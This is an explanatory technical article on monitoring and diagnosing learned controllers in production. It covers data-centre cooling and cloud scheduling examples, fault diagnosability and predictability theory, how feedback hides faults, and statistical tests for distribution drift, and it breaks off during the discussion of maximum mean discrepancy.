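# Monitoring and diagnosing learned controllers in production

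## What is a learned controller, and where is one used?

A learned controller is a trained model that repeatedly observes a system and chooses actions that change it. The system may be a data centre's cooling plant, a server's clock speed, the rate at which a computer sends data over a network, or a robot's arm. Engineers have long automated such jobs with rules they wrote and tuned by hand. A learned controller gets its behaviour from data instead, and can use less energy or time than those rules do. It can also go wrong in ways nobody planned for, so operators monitor it with a program that computes signals from the running controller and raises an alarm under a stated rule. Diagnosis means finding the cause of the problem.

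### Observation, action, policy and reward

Data-centre cooling is a useful running example because several operators have described their systems in detail. By August 2018, a model was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Gamble and Gao describe the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of settings would produce. Among the combinations that satisfy its safety constraints, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks the instructions before carrying them out.

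Researchers describe this kind of cycle using terms from reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that train a model by scoring the results of its actions. An observation is what the controller reads at one step, and an action is what it then sets. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. The reward is the numerical score for each result.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave these terms a concrete form for the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre. Their observation has about 80 numbers, which arrive every two to five minutes: temperatures and humidity around the servers, the condition of the cooling units, the temperature of the incoming water and the servers' power draw. For a room with 11 units the action has 22 numbers, a fan speed and a valve opening for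 each unit. The reward is

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fan speed of unit $m$, $o_m$ is its valve opening and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving it. $T_n$ is the temperature at sensor $n$ in the cold aisle, where the servers draw their air. The two $\rho$ terms are temperature limits, the $\beta$ terms are weights, and $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. Fan speed is cubed because a fan's power draw rises with the cube of its speed. The logarithms make the penalty rise gradually with temperature. A sensor five degrees below its limit adds less than 0.01 to its sum, a sensor at the limit adds about 0.7, and one five degrees above it adds about 5. The weights therefore set how much saved energy makes up for a degree of overheating.

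### How it differs from a classifier and from a rule

The controller and the room form a closed loop, meaning that the controller's actions change what it observes next. If a cooling controller runs the fans too slowly, the room warms, and the next reading reflects that change. The controller can then correct its mistake, but the warming can also take the room into conditions that the training data hardly covered, where the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. A classifier, which only sorts its inputs into categories, usually works outside such a loop. For example, when a spam filter mislabels a message, the error doesn't affect which message arrives next.

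*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws the same boundary. Ordinary prediction is enough unless actions affect later data, in which case forecasts and decisions depend on each other. Whether a model is part of a controller therefore depends more on its use than on its type. For example, a model that only predicts how long a virtual machine will run becomes part of a controller once a scheduler acts on the predictions, because the scheduler's choices change which servers are full.

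Hand-written rules also work in closed loops, as in a thermostat, but an engineer can read them. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes older cooling logic in which the building management system computed a target airflow from a few inputs, such as the servers' power draw, the cold-aisle temperature and the pressure difference between the aisles. The formula was often close to linear, so an engineer who disliked the result could find the responsible coefficient and change it. A neural network has thousands of coefficients or far more, none of which an engineer chose by hand, and nobody wrote down why it acts as it does. As a result, according to Microsoft Research's *On Engineering the Next Generation of Systems*, reviewers cannot establish that a model is correct by reading it, as they do with code, and operators struggle to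 work out which change to the model or its training data would improve a model that performs poorly.

Operators have some choice over how much of this opacity to accept, because it depends partly on how the controller is designed. In *Has Machine Learning for Systems Reached an Inflection Point?*, a keynote about work at Google, Maas (2025) recommended splitting a controller into a learned predictor and a conventional algorithm that tolerates the predictor's errors. Engineers can still read the algorithm, and if the predictor is a set of decision trees, they can at least see which inputs most affect its predictions.

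### Faults, failures, objectives and fallbacks

A fault is a defect or change that can cause trouble, such as a broken temperature sensor or a model that no longer matches the building. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering what it must, such as when servers overheat and shut down. A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for the service users receive, such as a limit on delay. A fallback is a simpler, better understood controller or setting that takes over when operators or software no longer trust the learned one, as Google's on-site cooling rules do.

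A fault can persist for a long time without causing a failure. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers as demand changes. Traffic has changed since its model was trained, so it now rents more servers than it needs. Users may not notice, because the operator pays for the extra servers.

The status of an SLO inside a controller is a matter of dispute. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, argue that an SLO is a condition the system must always hold, so that making it one term of a reward, to trade against other terms, is a category error. The reward of Zhan and colleagues treats its temperature limits in just that way, although they recorded no violation in 2,000 hours of tests. BCOOLER, a controller that DeepMind, Google and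 the building-equipment company Trane tried on two commercial cooling plants, keeps the limits out of the reward, which counts only energy. At each step it samples many possible actions and keeps an action $a$ in situation $s$ only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma(s,a) \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted sensor reading, $\sigma$ is the disagreement among several copies of the model, $\alpha$ sets the safety margin and $u$ is the limit. If no action passes, the plant's existing rules take over. The second design is easier to defend, but it still depends on the prediction: if $\mu$ is badly wrong and the copies agree with each other, an unsafe action passes.

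### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

Some controllers stop learning before they enter service. Google's scheduler for virtual machines uses a frozen model that its engineers train offline, test against past data and release gradually. According to Maas, the model stays accurate for months. The team ships it inside the scheduler's program file, so it passes through the same release tests as the rest of the code, but this means the model may already be out of date when it reaches production.

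BCOOLER's engineers retrained it every day on all the data collected so far, which grew by about ten thousand examples a month. Microsoft's *SOL* (2022) goes further and supports learning on each individual server. Gamble and Gao report that the gain of Google's cooling controller over historical performance rose from 12% to around 30% during nine months in service, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. They attribute the improvement to the additional data, though engineering changes in the same months could have contributed.

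Retraining a controller on new data is a smaller step than redesigning it. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning during a deployment from the analysis engineers do between deployments, when a large change in the environment may require a new algorithm.

The likely causes of a change in a controller's behaviour depend on whether the controller is frozen or still learning. A frozen controller's model does not change, so a change in its behaviour probably comes from its inputs or from the software and equipment around it. A controller that keeps learning can also change without any outside cause. The distinction can affect test results too. When Khilji and colleagues fed delayed measurements to a published autoscaler, whether it coped better than a simple threshold rule depended on whether they tested a frozen copy or one that kept learning.

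### Cooling

Cooling has some of the best-documented deployments. In 2021, Meta began a pilot in which a model directly set the supply airflow at one data-centre region. Meta trained the model in a physics-based simulator to avoid experimenting on live servers. Over the next few years, the pilot used 20% less supply-fan energy and 4% less water on average. In 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres. By August 2026, the method had reached the company's air-cooled fleet, according to *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), an article by a visiting video creator on Meta's news site. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, where learned control is at an earlier stage. *LC-Opt* (2025) offers a benchmark for comparing RL with a standard rule-based controller in such systems.

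Gamble and Gao's account shows that Google's data-centre cooling controller ran in 2018, but not that it still runs. Sources also disagree about what to call it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed RL because it may be predictive control, in which software forecasts the effect of each option and picks the best. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) present their own work on a Google server floor as RL, although their paper is titled *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*. The label hardly matters for monitoring, because a learned model chose the settings and its choices affected its next readings.

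Other learned controllers have run in live plants only as experiments. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) report that BCOOLER cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The team alternated control daily between BCOOLER and the existing controller, and compared only periods with similar weather and load. Zhan and colleagues measured savings of 14% to 21%. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a joint trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

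These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Meta's 20% refers to supply fans alone, Google's 30% to energy per unit of cooling, and BCOOLER's figures to the chiller plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures may give operators little idea of what they would save at their own sites.

### Cloud services

In cloud computing, operators have mostly put learned predictions inside conventional algorithms, and RL has not reached production at scale in service orchestration, the running of many cooperating services. For example, Google's virtual-machine (VM) scheduler, described in *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024), sorts VMs into four classes by predicted lifetime, from under an hour to as long as 1,000 hours. It tries to fill gaps on a server with VMs that should last at most a tenth as long as those already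 there. One of these shorter-lived VMs can run for several times its predicted lifetime and still finish before the others, so the server empties on schedule. Each prediction takes a median of nine microseconds, which matters in a cluster that handles 10 to 100 requests a second.

Microsoft's AutoSys, which tunes the configuration of running services, works on a slower cycle. The paper *AutoSys* (Liang, Xue and colleagues, 2020) draws on years of operating it and similar systems. For Bing's web search, AutoSys benchmarks candidate configurations, updates a model with the results and chooses the next candidates. It favours candidates that look promising, those for which the model's predictions are uncertain and those whose earlier measurements may have been spoiled by noise. A rule engine then checks the model's outputs and blocks configurations that engineers know to be bad. A week of tuning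 by AutoSys cut the 99th-percentile delay of one search component (the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) by up to 33.5% compared with long-term tuning by experts. On a key-value database, it matched the results of years of expert tuning in two days, which saved labour but did not improve speed.

Liang and colleagues found that learning in AutoSys used more resources than they expected, because drifting workloads and changes in deployment size often triggered retraining. Test machines did not always match the scale of production, and experiments on production itself were rarely feasible. Human error, such as entering the wrong range for a parameter, could also stop AutoSys from working properly.

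Consumer internet services also use reinforcement learning (RL) as one part of a conventional system. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, a conventional matching method assigns drivers every two seconds, and RL only estimates the long-run value that the method weighs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found few well-documented RL deployments outside games, language-model training and robotics. In those few, the learned part controls a narrow piece of an established system and typically improves on that system by one or two percent.

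### Operating systems, robots and agents

In operating systems and network software, learned control is still largely a research subject. Linux by default still sets its sending rate with CUBIC, which it adopted about 20 years ago. SIGOPS's *LDOS* describes the main attempt at a wholesale change, the Learning Directed Operating System, a project of four American universities. Its researchers argue that hand-written policies contain assumptions about workloads and hardware that no longer hold, and that each part of the system makes decisions without regard to the others. They plan to train policies offline, load them into a running kernel without a restart, and monitor whether applications get what they need. If not, the system would retrain the policy offline and update it. The researchers warn that a bad decision deep in an operating system can be catastrophic and hard to detect, whereas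 a chatbot's user can often recognise a bad answer.

SIGOPS also gives the example of a consumer robot that navigated well until its owner's software added an object-detection program. The operating system then missed the deadlines that the navigation controller depended on. This scheduling fault made navigation fail even though the controller had not changed. Learned controllers in road vehicles also depend on the surrounding software, and failures there can be more serious. Driverless taxis that rely on learned models already carry paying passengers in several American cities.

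A language-model agent that reads a service's logs and then restarts or reconfigures the service is a learned controller, because its commands change the logs it reads next. Related designs use smaller models. *Using RL-based Agent to Detect and Remediate ETL Pipeline Failures* (Benzon, 2026) presents one for repairing failed data-processing jobs on Amazon's cloud, with separate components for diagnosing the failure, choosing a repair, authorizing it and checking the result. A language-model agent is harder to confine. An engineer can limit each of the 22 numbers that a cooling controller sets, but an agent with access to a command line can do almost anything that an engineer could type.

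## What makes a controller diagnosable, and why does feedback make diagnosis hard?

Diagnosing a fault in a system run by a learned controller involves detecting the fault, isolating it and estimating its size. Suppose the servers in a cooled room are running warm. Detecting a fault means establishing that something has broken, since a hot afternoon or a burst of work could also warm them. Isolating it means finding the part responsible, which might be a stuck valve, a thermometer that reads low or a model that no longer fits the building. Estimating its size means finding out, for example, that a chiller has lost a third of its capacity. Detection alone may justify switching to the fallback, but an engineer or software agent has to isolate the fault before choosing a repair, and the fault's size affects how long the repair can wait.

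A controller is diagnosable if the available observations are enough to detect a fault and distinguish it from other faults within a bounded delay. Diagnosability depends on the controller, the equipment and the sensors together. If two faults always produce identical readings, no analysis of those readings can separate them.

### The formal definition

Control theorists have made this idea exact for discrete-event systems, which change state when events occur, such as a command or a change in a sensor reading. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996), in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, applied to heating and cooling equipment a definition that they had published in 1995. Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce. A monitor sees only some of the events in a sequence $s$, and $P(s)$ is what remains of $s$ after removing the others. The fault $f$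 is one of the events that the monitor cannot see. The system is diagnosable for $f$ if there is a number $n$ such that, for every sequence $sft$ in $L$ in which at least $n$ events follow the fault,

$$w \in L \ \text{ and } \ P(w) = P(sft) \ \Rightarrow \ w \text{ contains } f$$

The definition requires that, whenever the fault has occurred and the system has run for $n$ more events, every history that would have produced the same observations also contains the fault. The observations are then enough to conclude that the fault occurred, and $n$ is the bound on the delay.

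Sampath and colleagues cover isolation by grouping faults into types, such as all the ways a valve can stick closed. Every history that matches the observations must then contain a fault of the same type. The definition covers fault size only if engineers define separate types for, say, a 10% and a 50% loss of capacity.

### A valve with one sensor and with two

Consider a valve that admits chilled water to a cooling unit while a pump runs. A controller opens and closes the valve in turn, and the valve can stick while it is closed. This gives a small automaton, a model with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them:

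| State | Condition of valve | Last command | Pump pressure | Valve-stem position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | close | positive | down |
| 2 | healthy | open | positive | up |
| 3 | stuck closed | close | positive | down |
| 4 | stuck closed | open | positive | down |

The command to open moves the system from state 1 to 2, or from 3 to 4, and the command to close moves it back. The fault moves it from 1 to 3.

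Suppose the only sensor measures pump pressure. A monitor can keep a list of the states that fit everything it has observed. The list starts as states 1 and 3, becomes 2 and 4 after a command to open the valve, and returns to 1 and 3 after a command to close it. This cycle can repeat forever, and the list always contains one healthy and one faulty state, so no value of $n$ satisfies the definition.

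Adding a sensor that measures the valve stem's position makes the fault diagnosable with $n = 1$, without changing the controller or the monitoring method. At the next command to open, the sensor reads "up" if the valve is healthy and "down" if it is stuck.

A flow sensor would also work here, because no water passes through a stuck valve. Sampath and colleagues modelled a larger system in which the pump could fail as well. A pressure sensor and a flow sensor were not enough to make that system diagnosable, because once the pump has stopped, no water flows whatever the valve does. Replacing the flow sensor with a stem-position sensor made it diagnosable. Their model with the flow sensor had 130 states, and the automaton that tracked the possible states and faults had 245. In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows exponentially with the number of states in the model, but a running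 monitor needs to store only its current list of possible states and faults.

In another model, one flow sensor was enough to isolate two simultaneous faults. If the controller commands the valve to open when there is no demand for heat, the controller must be faulty. If the pump then starts and no water flows, the valve must also be stuck closed.

The controller's choices also affect which faults a monitor can detect. A valve that has stuck closed looks normal until the controller commands it to open, so Sampath and colleagues use a more lenient definition that requires a diagnosis only after the system has issued a command that would expose the fault. This is a reasonable way to judge equipment, but it allows faults to stay hidden from the operator of a learned controller. A policy that has found a cheaper way to cool a building might leave a backup valve closed for months, and nobody would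 learn that the valve had stuck until the building needed it. Operators can find such faults earlier by testing the valve at a quiet time.

The method requires a model of each component and a list of its possible faults. These are feasible to write for valves and pumps, but much harder for a neural network, which can make mistakes that nobody thought to list.

### Predicting a failure

Diagnosability permits an alarm that comes after the event. An operator who wants a warning beforehand needs a stronger property, predictability, which Genc and Lafortune (2009), in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, studied for single events. Miao, Jančar and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems*, restate the definition under the name prognosability. An event $e$ is predictable if there is a number $K$ such that every history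 ending in $e$ has an earlier part $t$, from before $e$ occurred, for which

$$P(w) = P(t), \ \ e \text{ not in } w, \ \ |v| \ge K \ \Rightarrow \ v \text{ contains } e$$

for every history $w$ in $L$ and every continuation $v$ of it. At some moment before the event, in other words, the observations must rule out every future in which the event never happens. Jéron, Marchand and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*, describe this as detecting that an event has become inevitable, strictly before it occurs. They prove that a predictable system is always diagnosable, and they give an example of a diagnosable system that is not predictable.

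The valve is another such example. Even with the stem sensor, operators cannot predict that it will stick, because nothing observable happens first. But they mainly want to predict the failure that follows a fault. Suppose the room always overheats ten minutes after a stuck valve receives a command to open. The stem sensor exposes the fault at the moment of the command, so the overheating is predictable ten minutes ahead. If the room sometimes stays cool anyway, the overheating no longer meets the definition of predictable because it is not inevitable, although most operators would still want the alarm.

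Miao and colleagues call the standard definition "all-or-nothing" because a single unpredictable route to the event disqualifies the whole system. In one of their examples, a fault is certain to follow after observing $a$ but may or may not follow after observing $b$, so the system fails the test. They propose a weaker property, which requires a definite warning on at least one route. This is closer to what an operator with limited sensors can achieve, but a system can satisfy it even if the one predictable route is rare. The weaker property is also harder to check. The method of Jéron and colleagues tests the strict property in time polynomial in the number of states, whereas testing the weak one is PSPACE-complete, so researchers do not expect a polynomial-time method to exist.

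These definitions measure warning in events, but an operator needs to know how much time is left before the fault. *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (Cassez and Grastien, 2013) therefore adds clocks to the automaton. In its example, an event $a$ can start either a harmless sequence, in which $b$ follows, or a dangerous one. In the dangerous sequence, $c$ occurs at time 3 and the fault occurs between times 5 and 6. A monitor without a clock must wait for $c$, which leaves at least two time units of warning. A monitor with a clock can raise the alarm at time 2 if $b$ has not occurred, which leaves at least three.

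Infrequent readings shorten the warning a monitor can give. If two minutes of silence prove that a failure is coming, and the failure cannot happen before minute six, a monitor that watches continuously gives four minutes' warning. If the monitor takes a reading every 36 seconds, its first reading after the two-minute mark comes at 2.4 minutes, which leaves 3.6 minutes' warning. The cooling controllers described earlier receive readings only every few minutes, so they could lose more warning time.

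### Interpretability, debuggability and observability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model made a decision or, on a looser definition, can predict what it will decide. It is a property of the model, whereas diagnosability also depends on the sensors. A controller with a few readable rules is easy to interpret, but if it has only a pressure sensor, engineers can't tell whether its valve has stuck. A sensor on the valve stem makes that fault diagnosable even if an opaque neural network controls the valve. Interpretability matters more when the fault may be in the model itself, such as when engineers must decide whether strange actions come from an outdated model or a faulty thermometer.

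Debuggability is the ability to both detect and resolve the problems that make a model misbehave. A controller is diagnosable but hard to debug if, for example, engineers can identify a stale model within an hour but then need weeks to collect the data for a new one.

In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs over a finite period determine its whole internal state. Diagnosability requires less, because a monitor only has to establish whether a particular fault has occurred. Software engineers use "observability" more loosely, to mean how well they can work out what a running service is doing from its logs, measurements and request traces. Collecting more of this data does not guarantee a diagnosis. In the valve example, even a thousand pressure readings a second would not distinguish state 2 from state 4.

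### How feedback hides a fault

A cooling controller acts on the difference between the measured temperature and its target. When a fault makes the room warmer, the controller cools harder until the difference disappears. The fault is still there, but the temperature, which operators watch most closely, is back to normal.

A faulty sensor can be even harder to notice. Suppose a thermometer starts to read two degrees too low. The controller reduces the cooling until the reading returns to the target, which leaves the room two degrees too warm even though the reading looks perfect. Without feedback, the reading would have stayed two degrees below its usual value, and an engineer might have noticed. A second thermometer would expose the fault in either case.

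*SoK* (2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensors, points out that feedback also helps monitoring. In a closed loop, the next reading depends largely on the controller's previous actions, so a monitor can predict it and compare the prediction with the measurement. Engineers call the difference a residual. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proves that, in its model of a closed loop, the effect of a fault is separate from the system's normal response and appears in the residual, so the residual is sufficient for detection. Unknown disturbances also affect the residual, so a large residual alone does not show whether a fault caused it, or which fault. The method also needs a good model of the healthy system.

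For a controller that engineers retrain often, such as BCOOLER, that model may soon stop representing healthy behavior. If a chiller slowly loses capacity, a model retrained on recent data learns how the weakened chiller behaves, so its predictions become accurate again and the residual shrinks. Keeping an older, frozen model as a reference would avoid this, but the reference becomes outdated as the building changes for reasons other than faults.

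Some researchers have looked for warning signs that do not require a detailed model of the system. One is critical slowing down, in which a system close to instability takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) reports growing evidence that this can predict instability in very different systems, but notes that earlier demonstrations on engineered systems left out the effect of an active controller. Because the controller keeps pushing the system back, it is often difficult to tell from critical slowing down alone exactly when control will fail.

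### A cooling plant that loses capacity

A simple calculation shows how feedback can hide a fault in one signal and reveal it in another. Suppose that a room's servers produce 50 units of heat and that its cooling plant can remove 100. The plant then loses one unit of capacity each week. Effort is the share of the available capacity that the controller uses, so after $t$ weeks it is

$$\text{effort} = \frac{\text{load}}{\text{capacity}} = \frac{50}{100 - t}$$

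| Week | Capacity | Effort | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | on target |
| 25 | 75 | 67% | on target |
| 37.5 | 62.5 | 80% | on target |
| 45 | 55 | 91% | on target |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | on target, with no reserve left |
| after 50 | below 50 | 100% | rising |

The temperature stays steady for 50 weeks, then climbs because the plant can no longer remove heat as fast as the servers produce it. During those 50 weeks, statistical tests for drift in the load or the temperature would find nothing, since neither changes. An alarm set at 80% effort would go off at week 37.5, giving 12.5 weeks' warning. If effort means fan speed, the electricity bill might also reveal the problem, since a fan at 80% speed draws about four times as much power as one at 50%.

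An alarm at 60% effort would go off in week 17 and give 33 weeks' warning. But a healthy plant would also set it off whenever the load reached 60 units. Operators can separate the two causes if they measure the load, because dividing load by effort gives the capacity. At week 37.5 the result is 50/0.8, or 62.5 units, which shows how much the plant has weakened but not which component is at fault.

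The 12.5 weeks also depend on a slow fault and a steady load. If the plant suddenly loses 60 units of capacity, effort jumps to 100% and the temperature starts to rise. A busier day can have the same effect on a plant that is already weak. At week 30 the plant has 70 units left and effort is 71%, so the alarm at 80% has not gone off. Because the controller is still compensating for the lost capacity, the room temperature doesn't show that the plant has less reserve. If the load then jumps to 75, the room overheats, although the original plant could have handled that load easily.

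### A slow server among balanced queues

The same thing happens in computer services that spread work across many servers. *Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data* (Kuang and Mendelson, 2025) studies a dispatcher that sends each new job to the server with the shortest queue. If one server slows down without breaking, its queue starts to grow, so the dispatcher sends it fewer jobs, and soon its queue is about as long as the others. Comparing average queue lengths is a common way to look for a slow server, but an engineer who does this may see nothing wrong. Kuang and Mendelson call this "adaptive information erasure". Their dispatcher follows a fixed rule, but a learned dispatcher that balanced the queues as well would cause the same problem, because the balancing is what hides the slowdown.

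They prove that the same problem affects a broad class of statistics, not only averages. Each statistic is calculated separately for each server from its queue lengths, and a rule flags a server whose statistic exceeds all the others by a set proportion. They define reliability as the probability of a correct answer when one server is slow or when none is, whichever is lower. Reliability falls to zero as the load approaches the maximum that the weakened system can handle. This holds for any fixed number of samples and any degree of slowdown, even if the engineer knows the degree in advance.

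The missing evidence is in the dispatcher's choices. For each recorded set of queue lengths, Kuang and Mendelson work out where the dispatcher would have sent a job had one arrived at that moment, and they call this the potential action. The statistic for server $k$ is its share of these choices over $N$ samples:

$$h_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{next job goes to server } k \text{, given the queues in sample } n)$$

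Under heavy load, every server is almost always busy. If one server works at a fraction $\alpha$ of normal speed, it finishes $\alpha$ jobs for every job a healthy server finishes. Its queue stays stable only if it also receives jobs in that proportion, so the ratio of its share of jobs to a healthy server's share approaches $\alpha$. With ten servers, one of them at half speed, the slow server's share is about 5.3% and each of the others has about 10.5%. A rule that flags any server whose share is less than 75% of every other server's would find it. The ratio of shares can therefore be used to detect the slowdown, isolate the slow server and estimate how much speed it has lost.

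For independent samples under heavy load, Kuang and Mendelson prove that the probability of a wrong answer with $K$ servers is at most

$$\max\left\{(K-1)\,e^{-(1-\alpha)^2N/32K^2},\ K\,e^{-(1-\alpha)^2N/8K^2}\right\}$$

The bound falls exponentially with the number of samples, but it is conservative. Guaranteeing 99% reliability for ten servers and a half-speed fault takes about 87,000 samples, but in simulations with ten servers, 2,000 samples taken ten time steps apart were enough for high reliability. At most one job arrived per step, so a service with 1,000 requests a second would collect those 2,000 samples in roughly 20 seconds. The simulated dashboard also smoothed its output over another 2,000 samples, which delays a clear signal.

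In simulations of 10, 20 and 30 servers at ordinary loads of 50% to 90%, the size estimate (the ratio of shares) differed from the true speed by at most 0.165. At 80% load, a server running at half speed appeared to run at 44% to 56% of full speed. Queue lengths remained somewhat useful in the simulations, unlike in the theorem's limit, but they were less reliable than potential actions in most cases.

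The theory assumes that at most one server slows down, that healthy servers are identical, and that the slowdown began before the first sample. The statistic is also uninformative if the dispatcher ignores the state of the queues, for instance by choosing servers at random. Kuang and Mendelson recommend using the statistic alongside other signals.

Engineers can calculate a learned dispatcher's potential actions by running its policy on recorded queue lengths. If they retrained the policy between recordings, however, its choices may have changed because of the new model rather than a slow server. Running one frozen copy of the policy on all the records removes only part of that ambiguity, because the new policy also changed the queues that the engineers recorded.

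## How is distribution drift measured while a controller runs?

Distribution drift is a change in the statistics of the conditions a controller encounters, relative to a reference period or its training data. A monitor measures it by comparing recent readings with reference readings, and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. Many of the statistical methods are decades old, but they are harder to apply in a closed loop because the controller's actions affect the readings and each reading depends on the one before it.

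### Drift in inputs, responses and rewards

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of control into its parts. Let $s$ be the true state of the system, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. Their joint probability is

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

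Most of these factors describe a separate mechanism, which can change while the others stay the same. For a running controller, three kinds of drift matter most:

| Drift in | What differs from the reference period | Example in a cooled room |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | $p(o)$ | a heatwave brings warmer incoming water |
| the response to actions | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | a clogged filter means that the same fan speed moves less air |
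| the relation between actions and reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | the operator gives energy use more weight, so the same fan speed earns a lower reward |

Operators rarely know the true state, so in practice they use observations in place of $s$ and $s'$.

These categories differ slightly from the usual ones for prediction models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) defines data drift as a change in the inputs and concept drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and predictions. A controller's inputs have two such relationships that can change, one with the system's next state and one with the reward.

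Inputs can drift because the system spends its time in different states, or because a sensor gives a different reading for the same state. The two causes can cancel out. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left of a room 70% of the time. Later it starts there only 30% of the time, but its camera image is mirrored. The images still show it on the left in 70% of starts, so a test of the images alone would not detect the change. The fault may become visible only when the robot moves and its view changes in the wrong direction.

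### How a controller shifts its own inputs

A controller's policy partly determines which states it meets. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of time that the system spends in state $s$ under policy $\pi$. In the long run,

$$d_\pi(s') = \sum_s\sum_a d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

If engineers replace $\pi$, then $d_\pi$ generally changes too, even though the system's response $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the same as before.

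Suppose a room is either cool or warm (above 25°C) at each reading. The old policy always runs the fans fast. A cool room then has a 10% chance of being warm at the next reading, and a warm room has a 90% chance of being cool. The room is warm 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%, of the time. A new policy saves energy by slowing the fans whenever the room is cool, which raises the chance of warming to 30%. The room is now warm 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of the time, even though the building, the weather and the sensors have not changed.

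Retraining a controller can change the inputs it receives. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a distributional shift, because no mechanism outside the learned policy has changed. But a monitor that tests only the inputs can't distinguish this change from a shift, and may raise an alarm after every substantial retraining.

Testing how the system responds to actions avoids much of the problem. In the example, a warm room with fast fans has the same 90% chance of cooling under both policies. *DARLING* (2026) uses this by running separate change detectors on the rewards and next states that follow each monitored pair of state and action. The method needs enough visits to each pair, and a new policy may stop visiting some of them. It is also impractical for a controller with 80 continuous readings, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Engineers can instead test for drift in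 the residuals, which are the gaps between predicted and measured readings.

### Comparing two samples of one variable

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single variable without assuming anything about the shape of its distribution. NIST's *Kolmogorov Smirnov Two Sample* gives the procedure. For each value that occurs in either sample, the monitor computes the share of reference readings up to that value, $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$, and the share of recent readings, $F_{\text{now}}(x)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

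$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{ref}}(x) - F_{\text{now}}(x)\right|$$

With $n$ reference readings and $m$ recent ones, the monitor raises an alarm at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$D > c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}, \qquad c(\alpha) = \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}$$

The significance level is the probability of a false alarm in one test when nothing has changed. According to *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, an archived Wikipedia article, $c$ is 1.36 at the 5% level and 1.63 at the 1% level.

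In the cooling example, the share of readings above 25°C rose from 10% to 25%, so $D$ should be at least about 0.15. A controller that takes a reading every two minutes collects 30 an hour. When one hour of data is compared with 1,000 reference readings, the 1% threshold is 0.30, so an hourly test would probably miss the change. The threshold falls to 0.15 after 134 readings, or about four and a half hours.

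Changes in spread are harder to detect than changes in the average. In one NIST example, samples of 249 and 79 readings have means of 20.1 and 30.5, and $D$ is 0.60, far above the 1% threshold of 0.21. In another, 50 and 62 simulated readings come from distributions with the same mean, but the second distribution is 1.7 times as wide. $D$ is 0.29, which is above the 5% threshold but below the 1% threshold.

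### Comparing many variables at once

Separate tests of each variable can miss a change in how the variables relate. For instance, fan speed and temperature might normally rise together. If a fault makes one rise while the other falls, each can still have the same distribution as before.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole sets of readings. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two readings. A common choice is $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which equals 1 for identical readings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are random reference readings and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random recent ones, then

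$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

The first two terms measure how similar readings are within each set, and the third measures how similar they are across the sets. If the distributions are the same, the result is zero apart from sampling error.

If the reference readings are (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the recent ones are (0, 1) and (1, 0), each variable takes the values 0 and 1 equally often in both sets, so a KS test of either variable gives $D=0$. With $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.684 within each set, counting each reading's similarity to itself, and 0.607 across sets. MMD² is therefore 2 × 0.684 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.15.

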